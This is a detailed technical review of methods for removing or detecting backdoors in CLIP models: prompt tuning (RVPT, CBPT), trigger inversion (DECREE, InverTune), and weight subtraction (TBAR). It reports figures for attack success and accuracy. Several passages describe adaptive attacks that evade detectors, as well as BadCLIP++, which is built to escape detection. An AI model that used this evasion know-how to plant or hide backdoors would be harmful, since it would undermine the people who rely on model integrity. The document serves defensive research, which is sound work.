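| All weights, on labelled ImageNet photographs | 60.71 / 10.09 | 59.22 / 0 |
| All weights, on Conceptual Captions pairs | 54.50 / 92.50 | 54.66 / 18.23 |
| Visual prompts only, on 16 ImageNet photographs per class | 64.32 / 98.14 | 61.81 / 2.76 |

Prompt tuning alone barely weakened the backdoor. Adding the repelling term removed it, and the term also worked when all the weights were trained. Fine-tuning all the weights on labelled photographs also performed well, but it replaces CLIP's text encoder with a fixed layer for the 1,000 classes, so the model can no longer classify images into categories that a user specifies.

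RVPT's accuracy was 61.81%, slightly above the backdoored model's 61.33% and slightly below the 62.01% that the original model scored before the attack. The same tuning on the labelled photographs without the repelling term raised accuracy to 64.32%, so the term lowered it by 2.5 points. RVPT retained 101% of the backdoored model's accuracy and 96% of the accuracy of the model tuned without the term.

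The paper's abstract reports that RVPT cuts the ASR from 89.70% to 2.76%, but 89.70% is the ASR after CleanCLIP. The undefended model's ASR was 99.83%. Zhang and colleagues ran CleanCLIP at low learning rates to protect clean accuracy, so higher rates would probably have removed more of the backdoor.

After RVPT, the model also correctly classified 53.90% of images with the BadCLIP trigger, compared with 55.34% for a CLIP model without a backdoor and 4.25% for the model after CleanCLIP. Tuning on one image per class brought the ASR of BadNet and Blended close to zero, while BadCLIP's fell below 5% with eight. The defender doesn't need images of the attacker's target class, since BadCLIP's ASR was 3.39% when the researchers left that class out of the tuning data.

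### Text prompts that move the decision boundary

A defender can also modify CLIP's text embeddings. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) plotted the image embeddings of a model backdoored with BadCLIP. Triggered images landed on the target class's side of the decision boundary, but some distance from genuine images of that class, so a better-placed boundary could separate the two groups.

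Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT) replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors, using a separate set for each class. Both encoders stay frozen. CBPT alternates between two steps.

The first step creates a dummy trigger for each clean training image. CBPT takes the wrong class that CLIP finds most similar to the image and treats it as the attacker's target. It then picks a real photograph of that class and optimises a layer of noise, δ, to minimise

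cos(image + δ, original image) − cos(image + δ, photograph of the assumed target)

The noise pushes the embedding away from the original picture and towards the assumed target. Kong and colleagues guide the noise with a photograph because the learned text vectors start out random and would guide it poorly early on.

The second step tunes the text vectors with three losses. The first penalises any confidence that the noisy image belongs to the assumed target. The second pulls the class probabilities for the noisy image towards those for the clean image, with more weight where CLIP already classifies the clean image confidently and correctly. The third is the ordinary classification loss on clean images.

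Kong and colleagues tested CBPT against seven attacks on a ResNet-50 CLIP. On average, it reduced the ASR from 85.17% to 0.39%, while ImageNet accuracy went from 58.87% to 58.86%. The largest fall in accuracy for any attack was 0.56 points. On the same models, CleanCLIP lowered accuracy by less than a point on average but left BadCLIP with an ASR of 94.44%.

There may be a small drop in accuracy despite the near-perfect match, as there was with RVPT, because CBPT trains on labelled ImageNet images and learned prompts usually classify better than handwritten ones. The right comparison would be with text prompts tuned on the same images without the two defensive losses.

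### What frozen weights guarantee

Freezing the weights guarantees that a user can restore the original model by detaching the prompts, but this restores the backdoor along with the model's abilities. While attached, the prompts change what the model computes, so its abilities can change as much as they would after retraining.

RVPT makes such changes likely because it discards features that don't help with the tuning task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that features that don't help on ImageNet may be the ones that distinguish classes in other datasets. Tuning prompts on ImageNet lowered the BadNet-attacked model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, from 31.47% to 16.52%. After CleanCLIP, which changed every weight of the same model, accuracy was 25.71%.

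CBPT has a different weakness. Its prompts do not change the image encoder, so the encoder produces the same embeddings as before for both clean and triggered images. An image search engine or a captioning model such as LLaVA built on that encoder would work as well as before but gain no protection from the backdoor. Even in classification, CBPT learns vectors only for the classes in the tuning data. For any other class, the user has to write an ordinary description, and CBPT does not move the decision boundary for that class.

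A defender could keep a separate set of prompts for each task and attach the right one each time. That would limit the damage to other abilities, but every task without its own prompts would still run on the backdoored model.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

CBPT's dummy triggers are specific to each image, whereas trigger inversion usually looks for one pattern that works on every image, as the attacker's trigger does. For each label of an ordinary classifier, the defender can search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to all images. A label that needs an unusually small pattern is probably the attacker's target. The defender can't search label by label with CLIP's image encoder because it has no list of labels.

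DECREE, which Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, developed to get round this problem, needs no target label. It relies on the similarity between triggered images that Carlini and Terzis had measured. In a backdoored encoder trained on small photographs, the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between images from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE therefore searches for a pattern and a mask, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, and solves:

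minimise the size of the mask, subject to average cos(stamped image p, stamped image q) > 0.99

Only a large pattern can usually have this effect on a clean encoder, so DECREE uses the size of the pattern it finds to detect backdoors. It divides the sum of the mask's values by the largest sum an input image could have, and reports a backdoor if the ratio is below 0.1.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It detected 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose attacker had used text as the target. The researchers suggest that using several captions for one target, such as "a picture of truck" and "a nice photo of truck", makes the triggered images cluster less tightly.

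They also tested DECREE against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the method and trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart. This raised the ratio to 0.14, enough to escape detection, but cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 69.9%, since the backdoor works by bringing those embeddings together. DECREE's main tests covered fixed patches, and Feng and colleagues report that it may fail on triggers spread over the whole image and on stealthier attacks.

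BadCLIP appeared after these tests, so they don't show whether DECREE detects it. BadCLIP's designers have since built a successor, *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), that is meant to stay effective against DECREE and other detectors. Although a small inverted trigger is good evidence of a backdoor, a model with a large one may still be backdoored.

DECREE only detects backdoors, but a defender can also use an inverted trigger to repair a model. Abdelraheem and colleagues use one to subtract a backdoor from CLIP's weights without knowing the attack.

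### InverTune

*InverTune* also inverts the trigger, but it works out the attacker's target class first. Sun, Li and colleagues presented the three-step method at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026.

**Finding the target.** InverTune optimises a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes any image towards some wrong class. The pattern is free to favour any class. In a backdoored model the attacker's target is usually the easiest wrong class to reach, so InverTune picks the class whose share of predictions rises most:

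target = the class with the largest (share of predictions with the perturbation − share without it)

With BadCLIP and the target "mushroom", the model labelled 6 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images as mushrooms before the perturbation and 48,623 afterwards. The signal was weaker for other attacks. Under BadEncoder, which attacks only the image encoder, the share of images labelled mushroom rose by only 4.2 points, though the next class rose by 0.6. Under WaNet, mushroom was 0.39 points ahead of agaric, a closely related class.

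**Inverting the trigger.** Knowing the target, InverTune searches for a mask and a pattern with

inversion loss = 5 × mismatch with the target's text + 0.5 × shift in the image embedding + 1 × visible change + 0.01 × mask size

The first term makes stamped images match the target's description better than other classes' descriptions. The other three keep the stamped image close to the original in appearance and embedding, and keep the pattern small. The loss uses only the image and the encoders' final embeddings, although the paper's abstract describes this step as an analysis of activation patterns. The method doesn't use activations inside the network until the third step.

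For BadCLIP, the inverted trigger sent 89.72% of images to the target, compared with 98.36% for the real trigger. The inverted trigger does not have to look like the real one, as long as it produces the same response inside the model.

**Tuning the neurons that respond.** InverTune compares each layer's average activations on clean images and on images with the inverted trigger:

layer's change = size of (clean average − triggered average) ÷ size of clean average

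It selects layers whose change is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In the ResNet-50, the last of four stages scored 1.38 and none of the others more than 0.18. Within the selected layers, a clustering algorithm splits the neurons into two groups by how much they change, and InverTune trains only the group with the larger changes:

tuning loss = activation gap between clean and triggered images + β × change in image-text similarity on clean images

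The second term preserves the model's normal behaviour by comparing the tuned model with the backdoored one. Tuning takes 200 steps on a single batch of 64 clean images.

The value of β largely determines how much capability the model keeps. With β = 0, the ASR was 0.004% and accuracy was 0.12%, so the model lost nearly all its accuracy along with the backdoor. Sun and colleagues chose 0.5, which gave 55.25% accuracy and an ASR of 0.49%. At 1.75, accuracy was 57.00%, but the ASR was 10.65%.

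### What InverTune's headline figures measure

Against BadCLIP on a ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet, InverTune reduced the ASR from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. The abstract describes these drops as a 97.87% reduction in average ASR and a 3.07% loss of clean accuracy, but both figures are percentage-point differences from this one case.

Both figures are relative to the backdoored model before the defence. A CLIP model without a backdoor scored 59.69% in the same study, so the total loss was 4.4 points. The defended model kept 95% of the backdoored model's score and 93% of the original's.

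Across all six attacks on the ResNet-50, InverTune lowered the average ASR from 90.22% to 0.34% and average accuracy from 57.55% to 54.96%. The BadEncoder attack had damaged its model badly enough that InverTune raised the accuracy by 2.7 points. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 points for the other five attacks.

Accuracy losses were larger on vision transformers. After BadCLIP attacks, InverTune lowered accuracy from 66.78% to 59.80% on a ViT-B/16 and from 60.97% to 54.83% on a ViT-B/32, while removing both backdoors almost completely. Ordinary fine-tuning left the ViT-B/16 at 63.01%, but the backdoor still worked on 83.75% of triggered images. So changing only selected neurons does not ensure a small loss. The loss may have been larger in the ViT-B/16 because those neurons were in three middle blocks, and every later block depends on their output.

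InverTune has a clear advantage when the suspect model is clean. Sun and colleagues ran it on a CLIP model without a backdoor. The first step picked a different class on different runs, and the inverted triggers worked on less than 0.2% of images. InverTune has little to correct when its inverted trigger does nothing, and accuracy fell only from 59.69% to 59.13% in one run and 59.02% in another. PAR, which pushes the embeddings away whether or not there is a backdoor, lowered the accuracy of Singh and colleagues' clean model by more than five points.

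### When the inverted trigger is wrong

Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of picking the wrong target class in the first step. They took the model whose real target was "mushroom" and ran the remaining steps with a different class as the target.

| Class the defender assumed | Accuracy (%) | ASR left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (the real target) | 55.25 | 0.49 |
| Agaric | 55.70 | 0.97 |
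| Maillot | 55.99 | 49.38 |
| Cardigan | 56.19 | 57.56 |
| Bee | 56.48 | 78.88 |

Guessing agaric as the target worked nearly as well as using the real one. The other wrong guesses left at least half of the backdoor in place, and clean accuracy was highest after the least effective repair. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the real ASR, and would choose that repair from these five if judging by clean accuracy alone.

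InverTune considers only the 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible targets, while an attacker on CLIP can choose any text. Sun and colleagues reply that the list will usually contain something close to the real target, but their example, agaric for mushroom, is a single, very favourable pair. If an attacker chose a company's name or a politician, the nearest ImageNet class might be unrelated to the target.

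Reconstructing the trigger imprecisely does less harm to the defense than identifying the wrong target class. Sun and colleagues built two adaptive attacks that train the backdoor to resist inversion. Under the stronger one, the inverted trigger worked on only 63.51% of images, but tuning with it still reduced the real trigger's ASR to 0.01%. Neither attack tried to plant a decoy that would mislead the defender in the first step, identifying the target class.

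But the pattern still has to act through the backdoor. When the researchers skipped the inversion and tuned against the universal perturbation from the first step, BadCLIP's ASR was 54.33%. Tuning against image-specific perturbations aimed at "mushroom" left an ASR of 33.42%. Both kinds of perturbation push images towards the target class, but apparently by a partly different route through the network than the backdoor's. This also gives reason to doubt that CBPT's dummy triggers closely resemble real ones, though CBPT uses them to move text embeddings, which may require less precision.

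Models with several backdoors need more than one round. With four BadCLIP triggers in one model, the first round left three of them working on 21% to 23% of images. A second round brought all four below 2.5%, and accuracy ended at 54.81%, down from 58.40%.

### Data and assumptions

None of the three repair methods requires the real trigger, the poisoned data or the pre-attack weights, but they differ in how much clean data they use and what they have to estimate.

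| Method | What it trains | Clean data | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVPT | Visual prompts | 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet | Nothing about the attack |
| CBPT | Text prompts for each class | Labelled images, tested with 1 to 16 per class | A likely wrong class for each image |
| InverTune | Neurons that respond to the inverted trigger | 50,000 ImageNet images, with 64 for the final tuning | The attacker's target class |

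Sun and colleagues point out that InverTune used a tenth as much data as they gave CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP and PAR. Those methods received 500,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, the same collection that the attacker had poisoned. InverTune's images came from ImageNet's training set, so they were independent of the attack but closely matched the main test. InverTune also did fairly well on COCO, which matched neither source. On the model attacked with BadCLIP, the share of images with a correct caption ranked in the top ten fell only from 71.32% to 69.58%.

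The repelling loss works much better when the tuning data match the test data. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning all the weights with this loss left an ASR of 18.23% when the defender used Conceptual Captions and 0% when the defender used labelled ImageNet photographs. They attribute the gap to the mismatch between web captions and the test classes. RVPT is meant for users such as hospitals, which adapt CLIP to one task and have a few trusted images for it, but someone repairing a general-purpose CLIP model for public release has no single task to tune for.

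## Experiments that subtract the backdoor from CLIP's weights

Abdelraheem and colleagues designed TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic) to repair a general-purpose CLIP without tuning it for any one task. The method trains a copy of the suspect model to respond more strongly to the trigger, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the suspect model. If the backdoor has its own direction in weight space, this should leave the model's other abilities intact.

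### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the arithmetic that TBAR uses. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a task and computed the weight update, which they called a task vector because they could add it to a model or subtract it:

task vector τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pretrained)

edited model = θ(pretrained) + λτ

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights. With λ = 1, the edited model is the fine-tuned one. With a negative λ, the weights move the opposite way and the model gets worse at the task.

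On a ViT-B/32 CLIP, subtracting task vectors cut average accuracy on eight tasks, from satellite images to traffic signs, from 48.3% to 24.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell from 63.4% to 60.9%. Ilharco and colleagues also tried random vectors of the same size in each layer. These lowered ImageNet accuracy almost as much, to 61.5%, but lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks only to 45.7%. Most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy may therefore come from moving the weights that far in any direction, while the forgetting depends on which direction they move.

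### Weight disentanglement

Subtraction is only selective if each task vector changes the model's behaviour on its own task and nowhere else. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named this property weight disentanglement. Favero and Frossard later worked on TBAR as well. Take several tasks with vectors τ₁, τ₂ and so on, and suppose that no image belongs to more than one task. A model with pretrained weights θ₀ is disentangled if its output f on any image x satisfies

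f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x belongs to task t

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks

The coefficients α set how much of each task vector is added to the model's weights. On a task's images, only that task's vector affects the model's output, and on all other images the model behaves as it did before editing.

Real models satisfy this only approximately. For two tasks, the disentanglement error counts how often adding the other task's vector changes a prediction:

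ξ(α₁, α₂) = share of task 1 images on which θ₀ + α₁τ₁ and θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ disagree + share of task 2 images on which θ₀ + α₂τ₂ and θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ disagree

The error ranges from 0, which means perfect separation, to 2. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found low error for a ViT-B/32 CLIP in a small region around the pretrained weights, and higher error once the coefficients exceeded 1. Networks with random weights lacked this separation, so pretraining must produce it.

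Large edits are therefore less selective than small ones. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), which transfers task vectors between different models, reports the same pattern. Subtracting at half strength lowered performance by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and 1.7 points on ImageNet. Subtracting at full strength lowered it by 35.2 and 6.7 points. Beyond full strength, performance on the unwanted task and the controls declined in parallel.

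### From hypothesis to algorithm

Abdelraheem and colleagues treat a backdoor as one more task. A backdoored model has learned to classify clean images and to give the attacker's answer on triggered ones. Their hypothesis is that these two behaviours have separate vectors, τ_c and τ_t, such that

f(x; θ₀ + α_c τ_c + α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ₀ + α_c τ_c) on clean images

f(x; θ₀ + α_c τ_c + α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ₀ + α_t τ_t) on triggered images

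If this is true, subtracting τ_t removes the backdoor and leaves the clean behaviour intact. But the equation omits the last case in the original definition, images that belong to neither task. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested the hypothesis with clean images from the dataset they had poisoned, so as tested it covers only the attacked task, not the rest of CLIP's abilities.

The defender doesn't have τ_t and has to estimate it:

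1. Collect a "forget set" of triggered images paired with the attacker's target label or caption.
2. Fine-tune the backdoored model, θ_b, on this set to get θ_b+t.
3. Take the difference, τ̂_t = θ_b+t − θ_b.
4. Subtract a scaled copy, so that the repaired model is θ_b − α τ̂_t, and choose α by trying a range of values on validation data.

None of these steps uses the pretrained weights, so TBAR could in principle repair a model that was trained from scratch on poisoned web data and has no clean earlier version. The experiments don't test that case, because Abdelraheem and colleagues planted every backdoor by fine-tuning a clean model.

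The forget set should contain only triggered examples. The trade-off between accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) got worse as the share of clean examples in the set grew. Fine-tuning on clean examples presumably puts some of the model's ordinary skill into the vector, so subtracting the vector removes that skill too.

### Experiments on one dataset at a time

In the simplest experiments, Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's image encoder, using SUN397 (scenes), CIFAR100 (small pictures of 100 kinds of object), or 45,000 ImageNet photographs. They poisoned 3% of each training set. The forget set was 2,000 triggered examples held out from the same dataset. Each figure is the average of four runs on a ViT-B/32.

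| Dataset and attack | Original accuracy (%) | Backdoored: accuracy / ASR (%) | After TBAR: accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, BadNet | 61.46 | 74.43 / 91.40 | 70.68 / 1.25 |
| SUN397, Blended | 61.46 | 74.72 / 99.92 | 73.36 / 0.00 |
| SUN397, WaNet | 61.46 | 74.71 / 99.62 | 73.31 / 0.00 |
| CIFAR100, BadNet | 62.46 | 88.77 / 99.96 | 85.61 / 0.02 |
| CIFAR100, Blended | 62.46 | 88.71 / 99.98 | 85.17 / 0.18 |
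| CIFAR100, WaNet | 62.46 | 88.66 / 99.72 | 87.61 / 0.04 |
| ImageNet, BadNet | 59.58 | 67.23 / 93.56 | 63.85 / 1.96 |
| ImageNet, Blended | 59.58 | 67.50 / 99.91 | 66.06 / 0.00 |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 59.58 | 67.64 / 99.86 | 65.77 / 0.00 |

TBAR removed nearly all of the backdoor every time and lowered accuracy by one to four points. For BadNet, how much of the backdoor remained varied a good deal between runs. On ImageNet, the remaining ASR was 1.96% with a standard deviation of 2.38. The results were not very sensitive to α, at least for WaNet, where changing it by 10% in either direction moved accuracy by less than half a point and hardly affected the ASR.

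These conditions are favourable because the poisoned data, forget set, validation images and test images all came from one dataset, and the table covers only the attacked task.

Other kinds of model lost more accuracy. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional CLIP, removing BadNet from the SUN397 model lowered accuracy from 76.99% to 67.48% and still left an ASR of 5.11%. On DINO, a transformer pretrained on images without text, removing either Blended or WaNet lowered accuracy by about five points. Abdelraheem and colleagues call the ConvNeXt and DINO losses modest, but the 9.5-point drop on ConvNeXt is close to what the small CLIP lost with CleanCLIP.

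### Reusing a trigger vector on another dataset

If the vector describes only the response to the trigger, it should also work on a model that learned the same backdoor from other data. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from the ImageNet models and subtracted them from the CIFAR100 and SUN397 models. All of these models had the same trigger. The CIFAR100 models also shared the ImageNet models' target label, "orange", while the target for the SUN397 models was "river".

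The ASR of all six backdoors fell to about 5% or lower, even where the target was different. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, since a vector that encoded only the target "orange" should have had little effect on a model whose target was "river". But the vector also encoded other content. For Blended on SUN397, the borrowed vector cut accuracy from 74.81% to 62.91% and left an ASR of 5.08%, whereas the dataset's own vector had reduced accuracy by less than two points.

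*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, tested transfer by adding one backdoor's vector, rather than subtracting it, to see whether this strengthened another backdoor. The effect was strong when the two backdoors differed only in the trigger's random seed or position, and weaker when they had different target classes or came from different datasets.

The same team tried to use transfer as a defence that needs no knowledge of the attack. They built a vector for a plain white square trigger and subtracted it while merging ten fine-tuned CLIP models, one of which contained an unknown backdoor. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack success rate fell only from 84.01% to 66.83%, so a generic vector is a poor substitute for one made with the right trigger.

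### Experiments on image-caption pairs

The larger experiments are the ones to compare with CleanCLIP because they start from the same backdoored models, whose poisoned captions were about bananas. For the forget set, Abdelraheem and colleagues stamped the real trigger on another 1,500 pairs from Conceptual Captions. They chose α using 5,000 images from ImageNet's training set and measured accuracy and ASR on ImageNet's validation set.

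They also ran gradient ascent on the same triggered pairs and repeated both methods with triggers that DECREE had inverted. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Model and attack | Backdoored | Gradient ascent, real trigger | TBAR, real trigger | Gradient ascent, inverted trigger | TBAR, inverted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNet | 61.69 / 84.48 | 59.89 / 7.95 | 59.28 / 0.38 | 60.41 / 8.30 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
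| ViT-B/32, Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 59.92 / 0.01 | 60.46 / 0.09 | 56.92 / 76.40 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 58.71 / 0.04 | 60.14 / 0.05 | 60.22 / 35.67 | 56.85 / 0.64 |
| ViT-L/14, BadNet | 74.89 / 99.93 | 74.08 / 0.00 | 74.16 / 0.14 | 74.38 / 49.32 | 74.26 / 15.28 |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 74.76 / 99.94 | 73.42 / 0.00 | 74.25 / 0.19 | 74.75 / 99.93 | 73.68 / 1.20 |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 74.76 / 99.80 | 73.17 / 0.02 | 74.08 / 0.19 | 74.12 / 0.00 | 74.42 / 0.00 |
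| ViT-L/14, BadCLIP | 74.83 / 99.97 | 73.20 / 0.02 | 72.67 / 0.14 | none | none |

With the real trigger, TBAR removed BadCLIP from the large model and lowered accuracy by about two points. CleanCLIP lowered it by four points and left an ASR of 73.63%. On the small model, unlearning BadCLIP reduced accuracy more than unlearning any other attack, from 61.41% to 56.58%.

For BadNet on the small model, TBAR kept 96.1% of the backdoored model's accuracy (59.28 ÷ 61.69) and 93.6% of the original model's (59.28 ÷ 63.34). Averaged over the four attacks on this model, the figures were 96.2% and 93.3%. For BadNet on ViT-L/14, comparing with the backdoored model or the original makes little difference, as the figures are 99.0% and 98.2%.

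CleanCLIP left the small model almost eight points below TBAR, probably partly because CleanCLIP used a learning rate ten times as high. TBAR also had examples of the real trigger, though more of them would not have helped much, since Abdelraheem and colleagues saw no clear improvement from larger forget sets.

### When the defender doesn't know the trigger

For the harder case, Abdelraheem and colleagues start from clean images and use DECREE to invert a trigger. They stamp the inverted trigger on images, see which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the backdoored model predicts, and write captions for that class from standard templates. These image-caption pairs form a substitute forget set, and they then apply TBAR as before.

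Choosing α is harder because the defender can't measure the real ASR. The researchers noticed that the real trigger kept getting weaker even after the inverted one had stopped working. They therefore keep raising α, typically for ten more steps, unless clean accuracy falls below 90% for ViT-B/32 or 98% for ViT-L/14. They could only have noticed the real trigger weakening by testing it, so their stopping rule depends partly on information that the defender lacks.

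The floor also affects how to interpret the main result, that the method preserves over 90% of clean accuracy when the trigger is unknown. Because the search stops at 90%, the preserved accuracy will be at least about 90%. For Blended on the small model, accuracy ended at 55.56%, or 90.5% of the backdoored model's, which is almost at the floor. The drop in ASR to 0.90% by that point is the informative part of the result.

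On ViT-L/14 under BadNet, the inverted trigger was not good enough for TBAR to remove the backdoor. TBAR kept 99.2% of the backdoored model's accuracy but left an ASR of 15.28%, so the real patch still worked on more than one image in seven. Accuracy was well above the 98% floor, which suggests the search ended because the inverted trigger no longer worked. A real defender would have thought the repair had succeeded. CleanCLIP reduced the ASR on this model to 1.38% but lowered accuracy by almost six points.

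DECREE worked better on triggers without a fixed patch than the warnings in its paper implied. WaNet warps the image and adds no pattern, yet DECREE found a patch that imitated the warping well enough for TBAR to bring the ASR below 1% on both models. DECREE only narrowly detected the backdoor in the small model, where the inverted WaNet trigger had a size ratio of 9.23%, just under the 10% threshold, compared with 14.74% for clean CLIP. DECREE did not detect BadCLIP, so there is no result for TBAR against BadCLIP without the real trigger.

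Identifying the attacker's target can also fail. For SIG, an attack that overlays wavy stripes, both the backdoored model and the original CLIP labelled every image carrying the inverted pattern as "television". Abdelraheem and colleagues found the real target, "banana", by comparing the two models' scores and picking the class that had shifted most. This requires a clean copy of the model, which the basic method does not need. Even with the right target, TBAR reached 55.41% accuracy and an ASR of 5.43%, both worse than gradient ascent's 56.52% and 3.01%.

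### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to make a model unlearn something. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce the loss on each example, and gradient ascent changes them to increase it. For one step, it is the same thing as TBAR. If L is the loss on the triggered examples and η the learning rate, a plain training step gives τ̂_t = −η∇L, and subtracting α times this vector gives

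θ_b − α τ̂_t = θ_b + αη∇L

which is an ascent step with learning rate αη. The methods separate as training goes on. TBAR's fine-tuning pushes the loss towards zero, where the gradients shrink and the weights settle. Gradient ascent pushes it upwards, where there is no limit.

With real triggers, one or two epochs of gradient ascent could match TBAR, but further training often caused sharp drops in clean accuracy, while TBAR stayed steady. In earlier work, Ilharco and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a ViT-B/32 forget ordinary tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell to 2.73%, but ImageNet accuracy also fell, to 0.25%.

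Gradient ascent was even less stable with inverted triggers. For Blended on ViT-L/14, under the same accuracy floor as TBAR, it left accuracy at 74.75% and the ASR at 99.93%, so it had essentially no effect on the backdoor. In earlier research on smaller models, gradient ascent was ineffective against poisoned data even with the true examples. Abdelraheem and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent and TBAR both work on CLIP because the backdoor stays separate in large pretrained models.

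A low ASR after gradient ascent can also hide a backdoor that has changed its target. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, call this trigger shifting and demonstrate it in text classifiers. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, derive it from the gradient of the usual classification loss. If p is the probability that the model gives a class and z is the raw score behind it, then

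change in loss per unit of z = p − 1 for the attacker's target

change in loss per unit of z = p for every other class

Raising the loss lowers the target class's score and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability. The class with the next-highest probability therefore gains the most, whether or not it is correct. With only two classes, the trigger starts to produce the other class.

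Zhao and colleagues check for this by putting the trigger in examples of every class and counting how many the model still labels correctly. To counter it, they weaken the ascent as unlearning proceeds. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same output for a text with and without the trigger, so they don't have to decide where the probability should go. A defender who knows the trigger could do the same with photographs.

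TBAR may be vulnerable too, because its first step is an ascent step. Abdelraheem and colleagues report the ASR for the original target and the accuracy on clean images, but not how often the repaired model recognises what is in a triggered image. RVPT and PAR both have results of that kind.

### Does successful subtraction prove disentanglement?

Abdelraheem and colleagues infer from these results, and from plots of the disentanglement error, that CLIP stores the backdoor separately from its clean knowledge. The plots need a clean vector to compare with the trigger vector, and the researchers define it as whatever remains of the attack's weight update. With α* as the scale that brings the ASR to zero,

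clean vector = (θ_b − θ₀) − α* τ̂_t

Anyone can split a weight update into a chosen vector and a remainder, so the split itself is no evidence. It also makes part of the test circular. Adding the clean vector to the original CLIP gives the repaired model, θ_b − α* τ̂_t, and adding both vectors gives the backdoored model. At full strength, the clean half of the error therefore measures how often these two models disagree on clean images. This is nearly the same as measuring how much accuracy TBAR preserved, which the researchers had already done.

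The triggered half of the error tests whether the original CLIP plus the trigger vector alone reacts to triggered images as the backdoored model does. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because TBAR computed the vector from the backdoored weights, which are some distance from the original ones. The plots show a large region where the total error is low, so both halves must be low there. The region's size matters, but its existence is weak evidence because the error is zero by definition when both coefficients are zero.

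The separation might also come partly from the method. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that disentanglement can come from the pretrained model or from how a researcher builds the vectors.

Pawlak and colleagues avoid the remainder by fine-tuning one CLIP on poisoned data and another on the clean version of the same task, then subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. When they added increasing amounts of this vector to the clean model, the ASR rose sharply and accuracy stayed stable. This is better evidence of separation than TBAR's plots, although this accuracy, too, was measured only on the attacked dataset.

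A random vector would have been another useful control. Ilharco and colleagues used one to show that the direction of the weight change matters, but Abdelraheem and colleagues report none for TBAR. A random vector probably would not have removed the backdoor, because fine-tuning on clean data changed the weights enough to lower accuracy by ten points and still left some backdoors working. But it would have shown how much of TBAR's accuracy loss comes from the backdoor's direction and how much from changing the weights at all.

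### What the trigger and the ImageNet images contribute

The results table shows roughly how much worse TBAR performs when the trigger is unknown. On the small model, using an inverted trigger lowered accuracy by 4.9 points for Blended and 3.3 for WaNet, but did not lower it for BadNet. On the large model, accuracy fell little, but the ASR for BadNet was 15 points higher. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which also includes tests on CLIP, treats access to real triggered samples as an idealised reference case. TBAR's best figures fall into that category, so only the inverted-trigger columns can be compared fairly with CleanCLIP.

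The procedure takes its candidates for the attacker's target from ImageNet's class names, which include "banana", and uses ImageNet training images to choose how far to move along the trigger vector. Tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting, so the ImageNet scores are probably accurate estimates of ImageNet performance. But if some other ability declined faster along the same direction, these images would not reveal it and the search would continue. Abdelraheem and colleagues checked two other datasets in an appendix and found only small losses.

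### Later objections

No independent team appears to have published a rerun of TBAR by early December 2026. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) compares its method with CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP and PAR, among others, but not with TBAR.

*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) argues that defences based on task arithmetic often can't eliminate backdoors from merged models without a substantial loss of clean performance, because they edit the weights directly. Its own method works on the model's internal features instead. Abdelraheem and colleagues, however, lost little accuracy in their test on merged models. They merged a model containing BadMerging, a backdoor designed to survive merging, with several clean ones. TBAR then reduced the ASR from 99.92% to 0.05%, while accuracy fell from 74.96% to 74.54%.

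Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, doubt that a low ASR for the known trigger means the backdoor is gone. They repaired ordinary image classifiers until the original trigger worked no better than chance, then searched for other patterns that shift the features in the same direction. These patterns often produced the attacker's label. However, they optimised a separate pattern for each image, and such patterns can fool even classifiers that never had a backdoor, so some of this success may be unrelated to the original backdoor. Nobody seems to have tried the search on a CLIP model repaired with TBAR.

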